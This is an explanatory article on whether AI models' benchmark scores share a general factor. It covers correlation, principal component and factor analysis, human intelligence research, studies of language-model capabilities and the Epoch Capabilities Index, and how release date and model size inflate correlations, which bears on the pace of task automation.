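# How AI capabilities correlate across tasks, and what this implies for the pace of automation

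## Tests, correlations and factors: the background

Developers and outside researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) models by giving them tests in mathematics, programming, law, reading and other subjects. A model that scores higher than others on one test usually does so on most of the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and developed many of the statistical tools for describing it, which researchers now apply to AI. The pattern also bears on whether AI, if it improves at everything together, will replace human work all at once or bit by bit.

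The phrase "improves at everything together" is ambiguous. It can mean that models which are better at one task are also better at the rest, or, much more strongly, that AI becomes good enough for every task at about the same time. The first can be true without the second, just as the same pupils can be top of the class in every subject even though the class finds Greek much harder than French.

### Scores and correlations

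A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually as a percentage of correct answers. A score matrix is a table of these scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The US standards agency NIST, for instance, has worked with a matrix of 22 models and three benchmarks. An invented matrix with four models is enough to show the arithmetic.

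| Model | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 75 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. At 1, the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line trend, so a high score in one column doesn't tend to go with a high or low score in the other. Here mathematics and coding correlate at 0.97, mathematics and reading at 0.88, and coding and reading at 0.77. The two correlations with reading are lower partly because model B scores slightly lower than model A in reading but higher on the other two tests.

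Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a set correlates positively. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) of the Santa Fe Institute applies the term to AI benchmarks and adds the condition that at least five models must have scores on both benchmarks in each pair. The table above would not meet that condition.

A test's difficulty does not affect these correlations. If every coding score in the table were halved, so that the best model got 32.5% instead of 65%, all three correlations would stay the same. The calculation uses only each model's distance from the column's average, relative to the column's spread.

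### Components, factors and chance

Three tests give only three correlations, which are easy to read individually, but twenty tests give 190. The usual way to condense them is principal component analysis. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the method as a search for weighted sums of the original variables, here the test scores, that keep as much of the variance (the spread of the scores) as possible.

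The analyst first standardises each column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with a wide range of scores does not dominate. Each model *i* then gets a single number:

*G*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ᵢₖ

Here *z*ᵢ₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test, *k* is the number of tests, and the weights *w* are the ones that make *G* vary most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would increase the variance without limit. The resulting values of *G*, one for each model, are the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

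For the invented table, the weights are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, nearly equal as in a plain average, and the four models' scores are −1.7, −0.9, 0.6 and 2.0. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3, and the first component captures 2.75 of that, or 92%. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, each component would capture a third of the variance with three tests and a twentieth with twenty, so a share of 60% is more impressive from twenty tests than from three.

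A loading measures how strongly a test reflects a component. Some analysts use the word for the component's weights, others for the correlation between the test and the component, which is easier to interpret. As correlations, the three loadings are 0.99 for mathematics, 0.96 for coding and 0.92 for reading. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variance that the component accounts for, so it does not account for about 15% of the variance in reading scores.

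Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounted for 78.8% of the variance, and all its loadings had the same sign. They read it as overall size, since a tooth that is longer than most tends to be wider and taller too. The second component, which accounted for 16.7%, contrasted length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. Size is a fair summary of how the teeth differ, but it isn't a separate part of the tooth.

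Factor analysis assumes that each score has a part due to one or more factors common to the tests and a remainder specific to that test, which includes luck and measurement error. It describes only the variance the tests have in common, whereas principal components describe their total variance. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. The same correlations are compatible with two interpretations of a factor. The paper *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls a factor "reflective" when researchers understand it as a real attribute that causes test performance, and "formative" when they understand it as a consequence of that performance.

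Chance can also produce high correlations, especially in small tables of scores. If two tests were unrelated and the scores on each followed a bell curve, a sample of four models would be as likely to show a correlation near 0.9 as one near 0. Larger samples are safer, but principal component analysis finds a direction of greatest variance even in pure noise.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, decides how many components to keep by comparing the real data with random data. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, extracts the components from each, and averages the variance of the first component, the second, and so on. The analyst keeps a real component only if it captures more variance than the average for the random components in the same position. Henry Kaiser's older rule keeps every component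 with a variance above 1, which is the variance of a single standardized test.

Dinno (2009), in *Implementing Horn's parallel analysis for principal component analysis and factor analysis*, compares the two rules on simulated data with 250 observations, 20 variables and four true components. The fifth component had a variance of 1.07, so Kaiser's rule kept it, but parallel analysis rejected it because the fifth component in the random tables averaged 1.21. Parallel analysis kept the fourth component, which had a variance of 1.66 against a random average of 1.25. A stricter variant compares each component with the 95th or 99th percentile of the random values instead of their average. Both versions only rule out components that could easily arise from chance correlations. If scores rise together because the newer models in a table are better at everything, the resulting component will pass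 easily.

### The human precedent

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared boys at a preparatory school on their standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics, their talent for music, and their pitch discrimination (the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart). All 15 pairwise correlations were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. The weakest was between music and pitch discrimination, which most people would have expected to be strongly correlated. Pitch discrimination had a much stronger correlation with Classics (0.66).

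Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether there was one such function or several, and expressly postponed the question of what it was. His evidence was also thin. The main series covered 22 boys, and his corrections for measurement error were so large that they produced correlations of 1.01 and 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. His estimate that the common factor outweighs everything specific to Classics by 99 to 1 depends on such corrections. The pattern that has lasted is the one in the raw correlations, which don't depend on them.

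Ilić and Gignac (2024) summarise the later research on people in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They report that the average correlation across a wide range of cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that a general factor, which psychologists call *g*, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in performance. These two findings are nearly equivalent, because if every pair of tests correlated at exactly 0.45, a single factor would account for exactly 45% of the variance.

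The result holds up well outside the rich Western countries where most of the testing has taken place. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, collected 97 samples with a total of 52,340 people. Of these samples, 71 clearly produced a single factor. Another 23 produced several factors that correlated enough to yield a single second-level factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, but this varied widely between samples (standard deviation 12.9 points). In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively.

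Real tables are often messier than that. According to *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, archived results from hundreds of IQ tests frequently include low, zero and negative correlations, and it may be right to drop the offending items from later versions of a test. This is reasonable when building a test, but it means the human manifold is tidy partly because test designers keep the items that correlate.

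Researchers still dispute what causes the correlations, with explanations ranging from one underlying ability to many overlapping skills. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* treats *g* as a universal statistical finding whose cause is unknown. It also reports that when a large group of people takes two different and varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly, so the ranking of people depends little on which tests the psychologist chose.

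All these findings concern differences between people. A factor that accounts for 45% of the variance in scores does not account for 45% of what a person can do. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face and follow a conversation, but abilities that everyone has to the same degree contribute no variance, so the factor does not reflect them. The results also depend on who is in the sample. In one of Spearman's other experiments, people with keener senses at first appeared less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39. Once he removed the influence of age, the correlation became +0.41.

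What makes one problem harder than another is a separate question, which psychology has mostly neglected. *Binet's Error* traces this neglect to the field's beginnings. Alfred Binet, who created the first intelligence test with Théodore Simon, laid the groundwork for a theory of difficulty, but most later researchers instead counted abilities and studied how they correlate.

In studies of AI, models take the place of people. The general factor then describes how models differ from one another, and does not measure how far any of them is from being able to do a given piece of work. Krakauer points out that models are also not independent draws from nature, because developers build each one to improve on its predecessors, train most of them on overlapping collections of internet text, and know in advance which benchmarks the public will look at. Any of these could produce a strong general factor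 among models, which would not have to mean what it means in people.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as checking an invoice, welding a joint or calming an angry customer. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A task is automated when a machine does it without a person, and assisted when a machine helps a person do it. Both can happen within one job. At an airport counter, a kiosk that prints boarding passes automates one of the agent's tasks, while software that searches for alternative flights assists with another. The agent still has a job, though there may be fewer agents.

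Much of the early research on wage inequality did not break work down into tasks, but treated technology as something that multiplies what a skilled or unskilled worker can produce. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) explain in *Tasks at work* that in the standard versions of such models, technology that favours skilled workers widens inequality but always raises the real wages of less skilled workers too. In the United States, however, the real wages of less-educated workers have stagnated or fallen over several decades.

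The task approach starts from the production process instead. Making a smartphone involves design, the manufacture of chips, batteries and cameras, assembly, quality control, inventory, marketing and transport. For each task, someone must decide whether to use skilled workers, unskilled workers, machines or a mix. A new technology changes those decisions task by task, so assembly may go to robots while design stays with engineers. Even if a machine can do a task, a firm has no reason to buy it if it costs more than the worker.

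Automation and assistance affect pay very differently. Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive at drilling and at nothing else. In their model, such improvements have fairly small effects on wages and inequality. They can lower the pay of the workers they help. If customers want little more drilling when drilling gets cheaper, firms need fewer hours of it. Automation always reduces labour's share of national income in the model, and can lower the real wages of the workers it displaces. Creating new tasks for people has the opposite effect.

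They divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5%. Today's AI models did not exist in this period, so the automation came mostly from industrial robots, dedicated equipment and conventional software, which took over particular tasks and left the others to people.

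## Evidence that one general factor accounts for most differences between models

Industrial robots and payroll programs each do a narrow range of tasks, so nobody needed to ask whether machines that were good at one kind of task were also good at others. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt almost any task that can be put into words, and hundreds of them now have scores on the same tests. Since 2023, researchers running factor analyses on these scores have consistently found high positive correlations between tests, but they have disagreed about how many factors are needed to explain the correlations.

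### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to identify the factors behind differences between models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection. The models ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the tasks included answering questions about a passage, school mathematics and predicting the next word of a text. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. A procedure that weighs fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

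The split into separate factors partly reflects the method of analysis, so it is weaker evidence against a general factor than it sounds. After extracting factors, analysts usually rotate them, which means turning the axes so that each one lies close to a cluster of tests. Rotation doesn't change the total variance the factors explain, but it divides whatever all the tests have in common among the factors. Some of that common part then reappears as correlation between the factors. In this study, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

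The average correlation of 0.56 gives a rough idea of how much of the variance the 27 standardised scores share. If each score gets the same weight, 1/√27, the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.6 out of a total of 27. The first principal component has the largest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1, so it must capture at least about 58% of the total.

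The three separate factors also depend on very few models. In the factor scores that Burnell and colleagues list, two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. A single small model, the "ada" version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, accounts for 56% of the variance in language modelling. Its score is very low, plausibly because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions, which moves a model away from simply continuing a text. Across the 29 models, such training correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). So one ability can be stronger where the other is weaker, but a sample of 29 models is weak evidence for how many separate abilities there are.

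The three-factor model also reproduced the observed correlations poorly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the tests are unrelated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because they had so few AI models to analyze. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors.

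*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed a much larger sample, all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face. Across 22 tests, the average correlation was 0.84, and a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten tests at random, extracted a general factor from each, and repeated this 100 times. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. Nearly all the tests in the pool were subject sections of one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so both sets consisted mostly of the same kind of question, which makes the high correlation less impressive.

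Many of the models were also near-copies of one another. Anyone can download a base model, train it a little further (fine-tuning) and enter the result on the leaderboard. Of 25 models that Ilić lists as a random selection, four have "Llama", the name of Meta's model, in their names. If 600 entries were variants of one weak base model and another 600 were variants of one strong one, almost every test would correlate with every other, even though the table would effectively contain only two models.

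In the later version, Ilić and Gignac addressed this objection by removing near-duplicates, partly with clustering software and partly by judgement, which reduced the sample from 3,862 models on the same leaderboard to 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and general knowledge. The average correlation between tests was still 0.73, with a range from 0.35 to 0.99.

Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, as in a leading theory of human intelligence. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a model with only one factor fitted badly. A bifactor model fitted well. In this model, every test reflects a general factor, and the reading and knowledge tests also reflect a smaller second one. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Its loadings averaged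 0.81, and the highest, 0.96, was for a set of questions on algebra and statistics. Ilić and Gignac chose this model after others had failed, and adjusted it for three pairs of very similar tests, so its good fit is partly a result of trying several models and adjusting the last one.

Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This statistic concerns the total that results from adding up all of a model's test scores, and gives the share of the variance in that total that comes from the general factor:

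ω = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / variance of the total

Each λ is a test's loading on the general factor. Omega is usually higher than the share of variance that the general factor explains in individual tests, because effects specific to single tests partly cancel out in a total while the general part accumulates. In people, omega is usually in the mid to high 0.80s. A value of 0.94 would make a language model's total score a purer measure of its general factor than a person's total score on an intelligence test.

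The article's other figures suggest a value lower than 0.94. Twelve loadings with an average of 0.81 add up to 9.72, which is about 94 when squared. The total score on twelve standardised tests with an average correlation of 0.73 has a variance of 12 + 132 × 0.73, or about 108. The ratio of 94 to 108 is 0.87, which is inside the human range. It is unclear where the 0.94 comes from.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because their range of tests was narrow. None of the tests was spatial, and they would expect a true general intelligence to show up in both verbal and spatial tests. They also considered, but did not settle, whether the factor reflects achievement, as in a school exam, more than intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to give people new problems, while a language model may have met similar material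 in training. In an earlier paper, Gignac and a colleague had argued that there may be more evidence for artificial achievement or expertise than for artificial intelligence.

### Newer models and harder tests

Those samples end in early 2024, and many of the tests are too easy for today's models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten harder benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks included graduate-level science, competition mathematics, scientific programming, long documents, and practical tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Parallel analysis again indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

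The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the science test, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 89% for GPQA Diamond and 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. The 75% figure is the average of the ten squared loadings.

This is better evidence of generality than Ilić's 85%, since writing code and operating a computer have less in common than two sections of a multiple-choice exam, but it doesn't show that there is only one factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis favoured a single factor even though a one-factor model fitted badly, and Haznitrama and colleagues don't report the fit statistics that would show whether their data have the same problem. They also tested ten models on a visual puzzle that involves picking the missing figure in a pattern.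 Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to settle much, but a set of benchmarks with more such puzzles might well have had a weaker general factor.

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a simpler approach, correlating models' scores on pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch uses rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between them. This suits benchmark scores, which bunch up near 0% on a hard test and near 100% on an easy one.

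Epoch AI then sorted the 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Its newsletter reports these figures and concludes that correlations within a category are only modestly stronger. Epoch AI's web page has two errors: the summary mentions 17 benchmarks, and the description of the analysis swaps the two correlations.

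Kearns points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates as well with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's data show some separation between fields, but the difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is small.

The individual correlations are imprecise because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated benchmarks would rank five models with a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance alone would not produce a median of 0.73 across 105 pairs, but Epoch AI notes that comparing models from different years raises the correlations.

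### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the scores

Most cells in a large table of models' benchmark scores are empty, because developers stop running old benchmarks once they become too easy and old models were never tested on the new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, enough to fill less than a fifth of the table. Averaging each model's scores would be misleading, because a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than a weaker one tested on easy ones. They instead estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models at the same time, a method Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

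Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores level off near 100% for models far above that point and near 0% for models far below it. The slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. The curve is steep when all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. It is shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

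The estimation goes as follows:

1. Keep only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that there is enough overlap.
2. Start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculate the predicted score for each filled cell of the table.
3. Adjust all the numbers together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty for large values.
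4. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, an easy fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum.

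For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On WinoGrande, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%, and GPT-5 a score of 93%. The test is too easy to show much of the gap between them. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, they would score 12% and 90%. If a new model took only this harder test and scored 50%, its capability would be 2.1, and the formula would predict a score of 89% on WinoGrande. The index can therefore compare models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models' scores link the benchmarks. In practice, each model needs at least four scores, and no single capability value ever fits them all exactly.

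Predictions based on one number per model account for 86% of the overall variation in scores, with a root-mean-square error of about ten percentage points. Some of this accuracy comes from knowing that certain benchmarks are harder than others, so the fit within each benchmark is a better measure of how well the predictions capture differences between models. On average, the predictions account for 71% of the variation within benchmarks that have more than 25 scores, and 81% within those that have more than 40. The S-shape isn't important, since straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fit about equally well.

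The formula's largest errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things, and a separate analysis by Epoch AI found a second dimension that separates models in a similar way.

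The ECI assumes a single dimension, so its good fit can't show that there is only one. A more independent check uses data that did not go into the index. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Both measures rise over time, which strengthens the correlation, but the combined score predicted task length better than most single benchmarks did.

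Unlike correlations, the index also shows how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the ability of the best models of the time, though they suspected that these difficulty estimates were too high because few models had scored well on those benchmarks.

### Why the percentages are not a ranking

Kearns also describes a 2024 analysis by Ruan and colleagues in which the first principal component of seven benchmarks captured about 80% of the variance. Taken together, these results don't necessarily show that AI has a stronger general factor than people, in whom it usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, or that the factor in AI weakened after 2023 and then recovered.

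| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | One factor | 85% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First principal component | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor beside a smaller one | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |

The choice of method alone can produce gaps of this size. The 66% figure excludes what the reading and knowledge tests share only with each other. For the same models and tests, a plain principal component analysis of the correlations Ilić and Gignac published gives about 76%.

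The choice of tests matters even more. Six of the twelve tests cover reading and general knowledge, and the first component of those six captures 95% of their variance. The first component of the other six, which are mostly mathematics, captures 67%. Researchers who used only the first six would therefore have reported a much stronger general factor than researchers who used only the other six.

The general factor's share of the variance also depends on the range of models tested. Suppose that differences in general ability contribute a variance of 1 to each test, and everything else, such as special training and luck, also contributes 1. The general factor then accounts for half the variance. If we add some much weaker and some much stronger models, so that general ability is spread twice as widely, its variance rises to 4, because variance grows with the square of the spread. The rest stays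 at 1, so the general factor's share rises to 80%, even though the tests and the original models haven't changed. Similarly, children aged five to fifteen would produce a far stronger general factor than a class of ten-year-olds taking the same tests.

Correlations among models are hard to compare with correlations among people. Human studies tend to use more varied tests, often including spatial ones, and people's scores are less reliable because people get tired and distracted. A language model can also answer thousands of questions in one test, which averages out much of the luck. Ilić and Gignac tried to allow for some of this by keeping only their six shortest tests, which lowered the average correlation among models from 0.73 to 0.63. Among people, the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60.

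## How model generation and size affect the correlations

Much of the variation in ability that strengthens the general factor exists because newer models are better than older ones, and models trained with more computing power are better than those trained with less. If both differences affect every skill, the skills will correlate across models even when nothing else connects them.

### How a trend creates a correlation

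Suppose a table lists coding and translation scores for equal numbers of models from two generations. The models in each generation came out in the same period and used similar methods. Within each generation, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, so a model that is good at coding for its generation is no more likely than the others to be good at translation. The newer generation scores *m* higher on average at both tasks.

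If we put the overall average at 0, the older models average −*m*/2 on each skill and the newer ones +*m*/2. The variance of each skill across the whole table is then the variance within generations, which is 1, plus the variance of the two generation averages, which is (*m*/2)², or *m*²/4. The covariance is the average product of a model's two deviations from the overall average. Differences within generations add nothing to it, because there the skills are unrelated. The generation averages add *m*²/4, since both deviations are negative for the old models and both are positive for the new ones. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

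*r* = (*m*²/4) / (1 + *m*²/4)

A gap of one standard deviation between the generations gives a correlation of 0.20, a gap of two gives 0.50, and a gap of four gives 0.80. With five such tests and a gap of four, the first principal component would capture 84% of the variance.

If the two skills have a correlation *c* within each generation, *c* is added to the top of the fraction. With *c* at −0.5 and *m* at 4, the pooled correlation is still 0.70. Coding and translation could therefore be negatively correlated among models of the same generation and still have a strong positive correlation in the full table.

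The correlation within a generation helps someone choose between two models from the same month, because it indicates whether the better coder is also likely to be the better translator. Forecasting what AI will be able to do in three years depends instead on the differences between generations, which show whether each new generation improves at everything. The trend across generations makes it harder for researchers to isolate a common ability, but forecasters of automation need it. It supports a forecast only while developers keep improving every skill, and the correlation doesn't show how large the improvements are.

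### What remains after allowing for release date

Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 partly reflects this effect. METR's task-length measure covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models from December 2024 onwards, so its rankings can more easily differ from those on other tests.

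Krakauer measured how much of the general factor is due to release date. The full table has 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of its cells are empty. Nineteen models have scores on all five of the main tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). The first principal component of these five scores captured 90% of the variance.

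Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and kept only the deviations from it, so that each model's score was relative to what was normal for its date. The lines rose by between 9 (MMLU) and 34 (MATH) percentage points a year, and date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After this correction, the first component still captured 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the correction, but that figure comes from a different set of eight tests. For these five, the average before the correction must have been about 0.87, because the first component captured 90% of the variance with nearly equal weights.

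The shared trend is too weak to explain the pattern alone. If it were the only link between two tests, their correlation would be the product of each test's correlation with date. Given the same numbers, no pair could exceed 0.72, which is well below the actual average. In the two-generation example, the gap would have to be about 1.9 to 3.2 standard deviations for the trend to account for as much of the variance as it does in these tests.

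However, a straight line doesn't remove the whole trend. According to Krakauer, the general factor grew faster from about the middle of 2024, and any shared departure from the line adds to the correlation between the tests. Companies also release small and large models at the same time, so differences in size remain.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of frontier models that includes benchmarks of economically valuable work, found a similar effect of release date. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the first of three factors. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. When they treated each base model, rather than each tested configuration, as one data point, the drop was 24.1 points, which exceeded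 the threshold.

They also adjusted for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for the 58 models where they knew it. In this group, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. The drop can be smaller with both adjustments because the figure is a share, which rises if adjusting for compute as well removes more variance from the other factors than from the first.

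Another way to limit the effect of the trend is to look only at recent models. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used 44 systems released after the training cutoffs of two current language models. For pairs of these systems, scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted which would do better on a given benchmark 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Release date was a worse predictor. Scores evidently still correlate among models of roughly the same age. In a related analysis, adding a language model's own estimate of a system's score to a prediction based on two general factors cut the squared error by 42%, so benchmarks also differ in predictable ways that the two factors miss.

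*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested whether old, weak models were responsible for the correlations among 56 benchmarks by repeating its analysis separately on older and newer models. Eight of its nine main results held in both groups. One of these was that benchmarks meant to measure the same capability agree with each other better than benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety. This gap grew from 0.21 to 0.38 among the newer models.

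### Whether reasoning models split the general factor

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and argued that the general factor rose and then fell. This analysis leaves out GPQA Diamond and uses the other four tests.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Variance of second component, as reported | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 – Feb 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
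| Mar 2023 – Mar 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Apr – Sep 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From Sep 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

On this account, the general factor was strongest when every company improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data. It weakened as companies began to specialise, and split when reasoning models arrived. These models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, work through a long series of steps before they answer. The second component in the last period supposedly separates the ability to search deeply for a solution from breadth of recall.

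The reported variances are too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models, because the calculation divides by *n* when it standardises the scores and by *n* − 1 when it computes the correlations. In the last period, for example, the first component has 1.8 times the variance of the second, or about 3.4. If that is 64% of the total, the total is 5.3, but four standardised tests have a total variance of exactly 4. The error doesn't affect each component's share of the variance. The last column gives the corrected variance of the second component, and an appendix to the paper prints the correct values for the two middle periods. With the correction, the second component falls below Kaiser's threshold of 1 in the first period but still passes it in the last.

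With only four models, the 64% in the last period is hard to tell apart from noise, and so is the apparent split. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain more than half of the variance on average by chance alone, and with three models it would explain more than 60%. Krakauer agrees that the data cannot confirm a second factor, and notes that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models. In every group large enough to test, parallel analysis supported exactly one factor.

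The fall from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods is slightly better supported. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation, because six months leave little time for a trend. But the models may instead have become more alike in general ability. The earlier period lasted 13 months and included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with complete scores, and GPT-4, which was more than halfway from Llama 2 to the strongest model. Average scores then rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for differences at the top.

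The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.73. If a single factor accounts for the correlations, the ratio of shared to specific variance fell from 9 to 2.7, a factor of 3.3. Because variance is the square of spread, this could happen if the models' spread in general ability shrank by a factor of 1.8. Specialisation could have the same effect, and seven or eight models in each period are too few to distinguish well between the two explanations.

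Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. With the first component subtracted from the five-test data, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction would produce roughly this result in any data. The first component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The correlations after removing only the time trend are more informative. They are all positive, ranging from 0.47 (school arithmetic and graduate science) to 0.90 (school arithmetic and short programs). So some skills go together more than others, but there is no sign that models gain one at the expense of another.

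The general factor stayed practically the same when the model DeepSeek V3 entered the data, although Krakauer describes a "great rotation" in which its meaning shifted. The direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, and two sets of weights at that angle have a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Training compute and observational scaling laws

Differences in size affect the correlations in the same way as differences between generations. Developers often release a family of models built with the same methods at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If the larger models are better at everything, test scores will correlate even among models released on the same day.

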